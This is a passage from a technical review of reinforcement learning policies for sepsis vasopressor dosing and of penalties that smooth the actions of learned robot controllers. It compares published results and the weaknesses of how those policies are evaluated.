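2. Sort the patients' conditions into 750 states, using vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Two further states stand for survival and death within 90 days.
3. Describe the treatment in each block as one of 25 combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor.
4. Count how often each treatment led from one state to another.
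5. Give a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, and find the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state.

The last step uses the equation

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and P is the share of recorded patients given treatment a in state s who then moved to s′. The reward r is zero until the patient reaches survival or death, and "max" takes the value of the best treatment in the next state. Researchers call Q an *action value*, and the policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q.

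This equation does not penalise changes of dose. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warned that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states and might therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressors. They also saw an advantage in a system that reassesses the dose every four hours, since distracted clinicians may leave a treatment unchanged after the patient's condition has changed. But they added that it is not clear that clinicians' inertia is always harmful.

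### How often the doses jumped

Jia and colleagues measured the problem in a related policy. They used the same kind of records and 25 treatments, but estimated the action values with a neural network. Their reward assigned 15 points to survival and −15 to death, and gave less weight to changes in organ function and lactate.

The five vasopressor levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. For a 70-kilogram patient, the top level is about 55 micrograms a minute, while the Australian guideline for norepinephrine gives steps of 0.5 to 2 micrograms a minute as an example. The researchers found the largest change between consecutive blocks for each of 2,160 test patients, and counted the patients with a jump between zero and the top level.

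| | Patients with such a jump | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians** | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| **Original learned policy** | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| **Modified policy** | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The original policy recommended vasopressors about 2.5 times as often as clinicians gave them, but it produced jumps in 13 times as many patients. So heavier use of the drugs is unlikely to explain all of the difference in jumps.

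These jumps are changes between four-hour blocks, so the dose need not change suddenly at the bedside. A nurse who raises the dose by 0.05 every 15 minutes goes from zero to 0.8 in four hours. Some of the 57 jumps in the clinicians' records may have been gradual increases like this, and a nurse could follow the policy's recommendations gradually too. The danger that Jia and colleagues describe arises if someone sets the pump directly to the new dose.

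The count also depends on how the clinicians' treatment affected the patients. If the policy recommends the top dose in one block, its next recommendation is for a patient who received the clinicians' dose instead. A patient given the top dose would probably have had higher blood pressure by then. The policy might therefore jump more or less often if clinicians followed it.

### Why small differences produce large jumps

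A policy that always picks the highest action value can swing between extremes when two values are almost equal. Suppose the values depend on the patient's mean arterial pressure m, in mmHg, as follows:

- no vasopressor: 8 + 0.05(m − 65)
- top dose: 8 − 0.05(m − 65)
- any dose in between: 7.9

At a pressure of 66 mmHg, the estimated value is 8.05 with no vasopressor and 7.95 with the top dose, so the policy recommends no drug. At 64 mmHg the two values are reversed, and it recommends the top dose. A fall of 2 mmHg, which could be an ordinary fluctuation, raises the recommended dose from 0 to 0.786. The two treatments differ by only about 1% in estimated value, so leaving the dose unchanged would reduce that value very little.

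An action-change penalty of 0.2 per unit of dose would stop this, because the full jump would incur a penalty of 0.157, more than the 0.1 it gains at a pressure of 64. A policy that looks one step ahead would start the top dose only below about 63.4 and stop it only above about 66.6. In the deadband between those pressures, it would keep the patient on whichever of the two doses they were already receiving.

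Errors in the estimates are often larger than the differences between treatments. Ji and colleagues describe a woman who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, clinicians most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived (92%). The AI Clinician's method recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor. Clinicians had chosen that combination only 6 times in 632, but all six patients survived, so its observed survival rate was higher.

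Six survivors are weak evidence for the aggressive treatment, because all six would survive with probability 0.92⁶, or about 61%, even if it made no difference. If clinicians had tried ten rare treatments on six such patients each, and none made any difference, at least one treatment would almost certainly have a perfect record. A policy that selects the treatment with the highest estimate would then choose it.

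The same problem affected many other states. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. Clinicians had used it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 and a large dose in 49. Ji and colleagues did not count dose changes, but if the recommendations in two similar states are based on different small groups of patients, a slight change in a patient's condition could easily switch the recommendation from no drug to a large dose.

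They found these problems by *trajectory inspection*. They picked out patients for whom the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted a surprisingly good outcome, and used the model to simulate what would happen next. They then compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes. One patient had died of lung cancer and pneumonia but survived in every simulation, even though the policy could change only his fluids and vasopressors.

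The simulations also left out weaning. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still on vasopressors in their last block, compared with 4.9% in the training records. This may be partly because the original method cut long stays off after 20 blocks and treated them as finished. Training on such a model does little to teach a policy to reduce vasopressors gradually, because simulated patients can be discharged while still receiving them.

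### Which part of the fix worked?

Jia and colleagues made two changes to their policy. They added the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step to the state, and they added a penalty to the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The penalty is

λ₂ max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

where V is the dose with the highest action value minus the previous dose, and λ₂ sets the weight. With only five dose levels, the penalty applies to a single kind of change, between 0 and 0.786. A change from 0.04 to 0.786 is 0.746, so it escapes both the penalty and the count of jumps. A policy could therefore improve its score by replacing zero with the lowest dose before jumping. Jia and colleagues do report that the recommendations became much smoother overall.

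The penalty may not have affected training. A neural network learns by following the *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change with a tiny change in each of the network's weights. But a tiny change in the weights almost never alters which dose has the highest value. If no drug has a value of 7.95 and the top dose 8.05, changing either by 0.001 still leaves the top dose highest. V and the penalty then stay the same, so the penalty's gradient is zero. Raising λ₂ doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero. The penalty would work only if the program replaced the choice of dose with a smooth approximation, such as an average of all five doses weighted towards those with higher values.

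If the penalty did nothing, the new information in the state may have produced the improvement. A pressure of 65 means something different after a sharp increase in dose than after a reduction, and the modified network could distinguish these cases. The improvement could also be due to chance. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* tested a similar method on sepsis and found that the policy could change significantly with the choice of inputs or even the random numbers used in training.

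Jia and colleagues report results for one policy with neither change and one with both. Training some policies with only the new state information and others with only the penalty, several times each, would show which change mattered. A follow-up, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), also made both changes together. It adds a safeguard outside the policy, in which the doctor decides on a dose before seeing the recommendation and then makes the final decision.

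Putting the penalty in the reward would avoid the gradient problem, because it would change the action values the network learns. Robotics researchers also use smoothness penalties that act directly on a policy's outputs.

### What the estimated values can show

The table's last column seems to suggest that abrupt dose changes are good for patients. The original policy's estimated value is 3.74 higher than the clinicians', but the modified policy's is only 0.91 higher, so reducing the jumps seems to have removed three-quarters of the benefit.

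But the clinicians' 7.16 is the average reward in the test records, while Jia and colleagues estimated the learned policies' values with a fitted model of how patients respond to treatment. If the model overestimates rewards, it inflates the learned policies' values but not the clinicians'. The modified policy may have a lower value because abrupt dose changes help patients, or because it stays closer to the recorded treatment, where the model is less likely to overestimate rewards.

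The records contain little evidence about the effects of a jump, because clinicians seldom made one and the patients involved were probably unusual. A jump from zero to the top dose may mark a patient who suddenly became much worse. A drop from the top dose to zero may mean that clinicians had stopped trying to prolong life. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines this second problem. In both cases, patients would often die after the jump but not because of it. Jia and colleagues excluded patients from whom clinicians might have withdrawn treatment, but such exclusions are imperfect.

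These influences make abrupt dose changes look worse than they are, while a few patients who survived by chance can make them look better. The four-hour blocks, like an hourly chart, can also hide a collapse in blood pressure. The estimated values therefore cannot show whether abrupt dose changes would help or harm patients.

Jia and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual dose matched the recommended one. This is weak evidence too, because a policy that never recommended vasopressors could produce the same result. It would match the treatment of patients who received none, and these patients were generally less ill. Ji and colleagues note that other evaluations have given high scores to a policy of giving no drugs.

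### Learning the limits from clinicians

In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) tried to infer clinicians' unwritten limits from their records instead of writing a penalty by hand. They began with a published method that could choose any vasopressor dose instead of one of five levels. Changes above 0.75 µg/kg/min made up 2.45% of physicians' dose changes and 21% of the learned policy's. The gap that Jia and colleagues found therefore also occurs in a policy that isn't limited to five doses.

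Fang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate both the clinicians' treatment and the patients' responses. They then used it to generate treatment sequences with unrealistically high rewards, assuming that an agent pursuing such rewards would break the clinicians' unwritten rules. They trained a second network to give the generated sequences a high penalty and the real ones a low penalty. Its input included the patient's history as well as the present state, so it could in principle detect an abrupt change. Finally, they trained a policy to maximise reward while keeping the total penalty below a limit.

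The new policy made no dose changes above 0.75, but its highest dose was only 0.11, so it couldn't have made one whether or not it had learned to dose gradually. Fang and colleagues describe its doses as appropriate and not overly conservative, and they give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range. But physicians went above 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, and some of those patients may have needed it. A hand-written cost function produced a policy that gave no vasopressors at all.

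To test whether the policy might save lives, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died, and ranked them by the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Among the half with the smallest differences, 65% had survived, compared with 51% for the method they started from. The same kind of policy reached 62% even without a penalty for unsafe treatment. But a low-dose policy will be closest to the treatment of patients who needed little of the drug, and those patients are more likely to survive.

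### When the learned policy looked safer

A different definition of danger gives a more favourable picture of the AI Clinician. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards, using expert opinion and the medical literature:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is very low;
- giving the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high;
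- giving no fluid when both blood pressure and the pressure in the large veins are low;
- giving the most fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much.

The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous treatments than clinicians gave in three of the four situations. The difference was not statistically significant in the other, where patients with low blood pressure and low venous pressure received no fluid. Across all 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079. Festor and colleagues, who included some of the system's developers, then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision in the records. The retrained system made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

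All four hazards concern a dose that is wrong for the patient's current condition rather than a change of dose, so the results are compatible with those of Jia and colleagues. For example, if a patient is on 0.786 µg/kg/min and their pressure has risen to 100, keeping the dose there is a hazard under Festor and colleagues' definition, while stopping the drug in one step is a hazard under the definition Jia and colleagues used. Lowering the dose to 0.27 in the next block and to zero in the one after avoids both.

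Some of the clinicians' hazardous decisions look like harmful inertia. Festor and colleagues suggest that patients with high pressure may have needed a large dose earlier and been left on it by mistake. A policy that sets each dose from the patient's present state alone is less likely to make that error, but it can also change the dose abruptly because it ignores earlier doses.

Other decisions may have been deliberate. When blood pressure was very low, clinicians gave little or no treatment in 53.7% of cases. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less severely ill, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low reading. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that this field has no agreed standard for correct treatment, so any definition of an unsafe dose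 can be disputed.

The estimated values here are even harder to believe than those for Jia's policies. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5 and the retrained version 90, while clinicians scored about 0. If survival is worth 100 and death −100, a score of 99.5 implies that more than 99% of patients survive. Habli and colleagues put the actual 90-day death rate at around 20%, and better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths.

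### Building small steps into the actions

Designers can also prevent jumps by limiting what the policy may recommend. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, a method for controlling two vasopressors, offers "directional" dosing as one option, in response to clinicians' complaints about unworkable recommendations. A policy that can only raise or lower the dose by a fixed amount, or keep it the same, cannot go from zero to the top dose in one step.

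Such a limit makes sense only if the policy acts at short intervals. With steps of 0.05 µg/kg/min, reaching 0.786 takes 16 steps, which means four hours if the policy acts every 15 minutes but more than two and a half days if it acts every four hours. A patient in severe shock could die in that time. Sun found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that policies trained with intervals of one or two hours performed best overall in one of the two set-ups tested. That comparison also relies on estimated values, but shorter intervals have the further advantage of being able to represent gradual treatment.

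### How fragile the evaluations are

Off-policy evaluation can rank the same policies very differently depending on the method used. Fang and colleagues compared their policy with nine others using two common methods. Weighted importance sampling reweights patients, as in the arthritis study. The doubly robust method combines such weights with a model of patients' outcomes. Their policy came first under weighted importance sampling and last under the doubly robust method. A policy that gave every patient the maximum dose came second under the doubly robust method. Random treatment beat three of the four standard learning methods under both evaluations.

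*Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of the field, reports a similar result from more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The ranking of learned policies varied with the evaluation method and how researchers had set up the problem, and random policies sometimes ranked above them.

Some researchers test policies on simulated patients instead. But a simulation built from records has to make assumptions about treatments that clinicians almost never gave, so the score of a policy that makes abrupt changes depends partly on those assumptions. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses a simulated sepsis task built from the Boston records and warns that scores on such benchmarks are not clinical evidence.

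Adding more patients does not solve the problem if the records omit the reasons for treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. With a standard reward, it found a small apparent gain over clinicians that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome made the gain larger and the evidence seemingly very strong (p = 0.0002). But when the paper compared five families of learning methods using a common reward, it found no evidence of improvement. It attributes the apparent gain to confounding, in which unrecorded differences between patients affected both their treatment and their outcomes.

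A policy that only imitates clinicians ignores patients' outcomes, but one that maximises estimated value can favour treatments for which the records offer little evidence. Methods that keep a policy near clinicians' choices are a compromise. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that researchers should require stronger evidence for treatments that act immediately or do irreversible harm. This would apply to sudden changes of vasopressor.

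### Starting a second drug earlier

The OVISS study examined when to start vasopressin, a narrower question that doctors can test more easily. Doctors may add this second vasopressor when norepinephrine does not raise a patient's blood pressure enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on records from 227 other American hospitals. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and the norepinephrine dose. Because the policy decides only when to start one drug, it cannot swing between high and low doses.

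The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians did so in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min rather than the clinicians' 0.37. Current guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. If the policy is right, many clinicians wait too long, which would be therapeutic inertia.

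Patients whose treatment matched the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). If 40% of the other patients died, about 35% of those whose treatment matched would have died, a relative risk of 0.88. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for changes in the patients' condition and ran several checks for confounding. But their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and both could affect survival.

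*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution about the OVISS result because the benefit is larger than randomised trials of vasopressin suggest. Those trials found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 1.04. The OVISS result lies just inside the favourable end of that range. The trials mostly tested whether vasopressin helps, but the benefit may depend on when doctors start it.

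*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. Hospitals are assigned to start it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, though doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when a patient's condition calls for it. The trial does not test the OVISS policy, but it can show whether waiting for the higher dose protects patients or only delays useful treatment.

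## Simulation and robot experiments: penalising changes of action

Researchers cannot tell from hospital records how a learned policy's abrupt changes of action would affect patients. With simulators and robots, they can train the same controller with and without a penalty on such changes and compare the results. In these experiments, a moderate penalty usually removes useless oscillation and sometimes improves performance, but a heavy penalty can prevent the controller from learning fast movements.

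### Why trained controllers jitter

A learned policy typically sends new commands to a robot's motors 30 to 50 times a second. These commands often jump back and forth from one step to the next, which engineers call jitter. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning does not account for smoothness. Steady and jittery commands can earn the same reward, like the nurse's two dose schedules.

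The training process can also cause jitter. To explore, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's commands and reinforces those that score well. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026), some rapidly varying commands earn high rewards this way, and the policy learns to reproduce them. Mysore and colleagues found jitter even in a very simple problem, where the agent sees its distance from a goal and should move exactly that far. Their trained agents acted almost like a switch with two settings and oscillated around the goal. Moving steadily would have earned more reward, so the training was at fault. The researchers suspect that agents learn to oscillate early and then fail to unlearn it.

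Jitter does little harm in simulation because a simulated limb is heavy enough to smooth out rapid commands, and a simulated motor usually doesn't overheat or wear out. The difference from real hardware showed when Mysore and colleagues flew a small drone with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had carefully tuned its reward for smoothness in simulation. Its commands oscillated on the real drone, which drew 22.87 amps on average, compared with 8.07 amps under a conventional controller.

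Even an engineer who knew exactly how the drone would respond to every command would avoid commands that heat the motors for no benefit. This kind of inertia protects the motors, which the reward doesn't take into account.

### Controllers that use only extreme actions

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, tested how much standard benchmarks depend on moderate actions. A robot's policy normally chooses from a continuous range of commands. The researchers allowed it only the minimum and maximum command for each motor, and trained it with four algorithms on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite benchmark. With a few exceptions, these restricted policies did about as well as ordinary ones, which often chose extreme commands too.

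Theory predicts this result when the reward depends only on the state, as it did in six of the eight tasks. In the other two, the reward also penalised effort. One of these tasks was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. The two-valued policy succeeded but kept losing reward while balancing, because it couldn't make small pushes.

Seyde and colleagues also delayed the sensor readings, dropped some of them and added noise to others. The two-valued policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones, probably because the simulated bodies smoothed out the jumps. So a high score on these benchmarks, even with noisy sensors, is weak evidence that a policy is suitable for a real machine. The scores mostly measure whether the simulated body moves as it should. They leave out wear and overheating, so learning smooth control doesn't raise an algorithm's score.

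### Penalising changes in the reward

The most common remedy is to put an action-change penalty in the reward. In its squared form, the reward at each step becomes

r_t − w‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖²

Here r_t is the original reward at step t, a_t is the set of motor commands, the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared changes in all the motor commands, and w is the weight of the penalty. As with drug doses, the state has to include the previous action.

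A policy learns from such a penalty only indirectly, by happening to try smoother actions and receiving a higher total reward for them. Xie and colleagues say that designers tend to keep the penalty's weight low to avoid weakening the task reward, and that the penalty may then have little effect on difficult tasks.

Penalties can also discourage exploration. Seyde and colleagues changed some tasks so that the agent received a reward only when it came close to succeeding, and added a penalty on the size of its actions. The ordinary policies earned nothing, because they learned to keep their actions small before they had found the reward. An action-change penalty could have the same effect, since an agent that never changes its action never incurs it. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite earlier reports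 that adding a penalty on action changes to the reward can even increase oscillation when rewards are rare.

### Building smoothness into the training loss

Mysore and colleagues put the penalty into the training loss instead, where it acts directly on the neural network that chooses the actions. They called their method Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. If J is the usual estimate of the policy's performance, CAPS maximises

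J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

where π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, penalises different actions in successive states. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, penalises different actions in similar states. For this comparison the program creates a similar state s̄ by adding a little random noise to s_t.

CAPS does not need the previous action in the state, because training can compute both actions from recorded states. Motor commands also vary continuously, so CAPS avoids the zero gradient that probably disabled the penalty on vasopressor jumps.

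To measure smoothness, Mysore and colleagues split the sequence of commands into n oscillations of different frequencies and calculated

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × Σ M_i f_i

where M_i is the size of the oscillation with frequency f_i, and f_s is the number of commands per second. An oscillation at 20 cycles a second counts twice as much as one of the same size at 10, and a lower score means smoother commands. Researchers still use this score, but it has limits. Scores from different tasks are not comparable, and a single necessary jump raises the score just as jitter does.

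On the real drone, the controllers performed as follows.

| | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Sm × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional controller** | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| **Neuroflight** | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| **Temporal term only** | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| **Spatial term only** | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| **CAPS (both terms)** | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS reduced the current by 79% and increased the tracking error by 79%. The researchers considered the larger error acceptable for flight. They also used a much simpler reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CAPS. But it may understate how reliable their method was, because the Neuroflight figures come from its best agent. Most Neuroflight agents could not fly the drone safely, while all the CAPS agents could.

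A simpler idea is to leave the policy unchanged and pass its commands through a filter, such as one that averages the last few. When Mysore and colleagues tried filters on a trained policy, it overshot the goal or lost control completely, because it had learned to control the system without a filter. Using a filter during training also failed when the policy could not observe its recent history. Xie and colleagues add that filters slow a controller's reaction to disturbances.

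### Steady changes and zigzags

The temporal term in CAPS treats a steady climb and a zigzag alike. In the sequences 4, 5, 6, 7 and 4, 5, 4, 5, the action changes by 1 at every step, so both incur the same penalty. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed penalising changes in the change:

‖(a_(t+1) − a_t) − (a_t − a_(t−1))‖

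The steady climb now has no penalty. In the zigzag, the change alternates between +1 and −1, so the penalty is 2 each time the direction reverses. The researchers also divide the penalty by, roughly, the distance between a_(t−1) and a_(t+1), so that it is largest when the action changes a lot but ends up near where it started.

They tested the method by training agents to follow a moving target. When the target moved in a smooth wave, the new method scored −14.2, an agent without a penalty −16.6 and CAPS −20.7, where a score closer to zero means better tracking. CAPS tracked the target worst but changed its actions least, by an average of 0.09 per step, compared with 0.17 for the new method and 0.29 without a penalty. When the target jumped between two levels, CAPS again did worst, while the new method matched the agent without a penalty.

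### Limiting how strongly the policy reacts to its readings

Many methods try to make a policy less sensitive to small changes in the state. Mathematicians call a policy *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a number K such that, for any two states,

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K‖s₁ − s₂‖

If K is 2, a sensor error of 0.1 can change the action by at most 0.2. But K also limits the response to real events. If a push changes the state by 1, the action can change by at most 2, even if the robot needs a change of 10 to stay upright. Several researchers therefore apply the limit only locally, so the policy can react strongly in some states and weakly in others.

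L2C2, which Taisuke Kobayashi introduced in 2022, chooses the region for each comparison from the robot's own movement. If the state changes from s to s′ in one step, the program compares the action in s with the action in a nearby state

s̃ = s + (s′ − s) × ε

where ε is a random number between −1 and 1, drawn separately for each sensor reading. The region is small when the robot is almost still and large when it moves fast.

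The original version smoothed very little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, identified three reasons:

- The penalty's weight fell as the largest ε, ignoring its sign, approached 1. With 50 readings that value averages 0.98, so almost every comparison had nearly the lowest weight.
- Their measure of the difference between two policies had an upper limit. Its gradient vanished when the policies differed most, which is when smoothing was most needed.
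- Training averaged the penalty over all states instead of concentrating on those where the policy was least smooth.

After they corrected these faults, the method smoothed much more effectively, but it also reduced performance in a simulated task where a four-legged robot had to run as fast as possible.

On a real four-legged robot, the smoothed policy eventually followed speed commands about as accurately as the unsmoothed one and used less energy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka then removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The unsmoothed robot, which had little margin of stability when it moved sideways, fell over, while the smoothed one kept up. This was a filmed demonstration, not a large trial, but it shows that smoothness can help a robot cope with sudden changes.

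ASAP, a method from Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. The network learns to predict its own next action, and training then penalises

‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_(t−1))‖²

where π_P(s_(t−1)) is the action predicted one step earlier. The prediction approximates the average action over all the states that might have come next, so the penalty weakens the response to random variation. It could also weaken the response to a push, because a push is equally hard to predict from the previous state. ASAP adds the penalty on zigzags from Lee and colleagues.

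Across six simulated tasks, ASAP reduced Sm by an average of 43.3% with one training algorithm and 27.9% with another. In the task with a one-legged hopping robot, it reduced Sm by 89.5%, but the average total reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang attribute the fall to too much smoothing when the robot had to change its actions quickly. It could also be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the scores was about 1,000. For a two-legged walker, the average reward rose from 2,654 to 3,128.

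ASAP also helped in a precision task, where it cut a simulated arm's average error in reaching a target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average reward hardly changed, but its standard deviation doubled. The researchers think smoothing restricted exploration and kept some agents from learning the task properly.

### Smooth in the state, fast over time

A policy can respond gently to each change in the state and still change its action quickly. Ahn and colleagues explain this with the equation

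da/dt = J × ds/dt

where da/dt and ds/dt are the rates at which the action and the state change over time. J is the policy's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each motor command changes when each reading changes slightly. Take a policy with one reading x and the rule a = 2x. If x changes by 0.01 per step during a slow walk, the action changes by only 0.02. In a somersault x might change by 1 per step, and the action would then change by 2 under the same rule.

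Conversely, a policy can act smoothly in simulation and still be sensitive to small sensor errors. Suppose the rule is a = 0.5x + 50y, and y stays constant in the simulator. If x changes by 0.1 per step, the action changes by only 0.05. On a real robot, an error of 0.01 in the sensor for y changes the action by another 0.5. A temporal penalty compares actions only in consecutive states, so it does not seem to penalise this sensitivity to y. CAPS includes a spatial term for this reason.

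Ahn and colleagues found that a temporal penalty gives more protection against noise than this suggests. When two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the action in each towards the action in the next state, and so pulls the two actions towards each other. If both are within 0.1 of the next action, they can differ by at most 0.2. The researchers proved more generally that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the average temporal penalty. The protection is weaker when neighbouring states rarely lead to the same next state.

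Their own method, CATS, uses only the temporal penalty and increases its weight steadily from zero during training, so that the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth. Across ten combinations of task and algorithm, it reduced Sm by 63.2% on average. It also outperformed other smoothing methods, but CATS was tuned for this comparison, whereas most of the other methods used existing settings.

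Increasing the penalty gradually mattered most in one test with a simulated four-legged robot. The policy's average reward was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with the gradually increasing penalty. The policy trained with the gradual penalty was less smooth than the one trained with the full penalty throughout, but far smoother than the one trained without a penalty. The heavy penalty therefore seems to have lowered the reward by keeping the policy from discovering good ways to move early in training.

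### When the penalty is too large

A penalty on changes of action can remove jitter at one weight and delay an emergency response at another. Suppose a legged robot sends 50 commands a second and looks only one step ahead. If a* is the best command without a penalty, p is the previous command and k is the penalty's weight, the robot chooses (a* + kp)/(1 + k). While it stands still, sensor noise makes a* alternate between −1 and 1. Then someone pushes it and a* jumps to 10. The robot will fall unless its command reaches 9 within 0.2 seconds, or ten steps.

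| Penalty weight (k) | Change per step while standing | Steps to reach 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | stays up, but jitters |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6 | stays up |
| 9 | 0.11 | 22 | falls |

A weight of 2 on the penalty for changes of action removes 80% of the jitter and leaves the robot time to recover. Raising the weight to 9 removes 95%, but the robot falls. A designer who measured only smoothness while the robot stood still would miss the falls and choose 9.

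A controller that minimised the same losses over all future steps would respond sooner. With k = 9 it would reach 9 in seven steps. But if k were about 19 or more, it would also be too late.

Xie and colleagues found a similar limit in training. They taught a simulated human to imitate recorded movements and tried three weights for the action-change penalty in the reward. They also tested an *action Jacobian penalty*, which adds 10‖J‖² to the training loss to make the commands less sensitive to the body's state. The table gives the average squared change of action per step. Lower numbers mean smoother control.

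| | No penalty | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Walking** | 0.0031 | 0.0032 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| **Table-tennis footwork** | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| **Backflip** | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.031 | learning failed | 0.042 |

No single weight was best for all three movements. With a weight of 1, the character learned walking and footwork more slowly but eventually imitated them better than with the lower weights. It failed to learn the backflip at that weight, while a weight of 0.1 only slowed its learning. These results are averages of only three training runs, but the failure on the backflip is much larger than the other differences.

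The Jacobian penalty worked for all three movements with the same weight, but it slowed training. With an ordinary network, training needed almost twice as many rounds, and each round took about 1.5 times as long. A simpler network that Xie and colleagues designed for the purpose avoided most of this slowdown, but its backflip was less smooth. They also note that the penalty limits how the action varies with the state, not with time, so it cannot guarantee smooth commands when the body has to move fast.

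The backflip may have failed because the heavy penalty stopped the character from finding a smooth enough version, not because none exists. Increasing the weight during training might have solved the problem, but Xie and colleagues kept each weight fixed.

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence when they trained controllers for a full-size humanoid robot to follow recorded human movements. On difficult movements kept out of training, their standard controller succeeded in 91.81% of attempts. Removing the penalties on effort and rapid changes raised success to 95.33%, but it also raised the average squared change of action from 0.54 to 1.46, which they considered too rough for a real robot. Because they removed both kinds of penalty together, the improvement may not come only from removing the action-change penalty.

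Heavy smoothing can also interfere with handling objects. In a manipulation task in *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), strong CAPS smoothing produced slightly less jerky movements than the study's own method but reduced the success rate to 73.3%.

### Remedies

**Penalties that depend on the situation.** The weight w can be a function of the state. In the example of the pushed robot, k could be 9 in normal conditions and 0.1 when the robot tilts too far. With the lower value, its command would reach 9.1 in a single step. The robot has to detect the emergency in time, and the designer should check that the policy doesn't learn to tilt on purpose to escape the penalty.

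Jiang and colleagues varied the penalties by type of movement. They distinguished physical limits, such as a joint's maximum torque, which protect the robot during any movement, from a general preference for gentle control, which can stop it from kicking. For fast movements, they trained a specialist policy that kept the penalties for exceeding physical limits but dropped those on effort and rapid change. They replaced the penalty on rapid change with a loss on changes in the rate of change, similar to that of Lee and colleagues. On fast movements from the training set, the specialist succeeded in 98.35% of attempts, compared with 96.41% for the standard controller.

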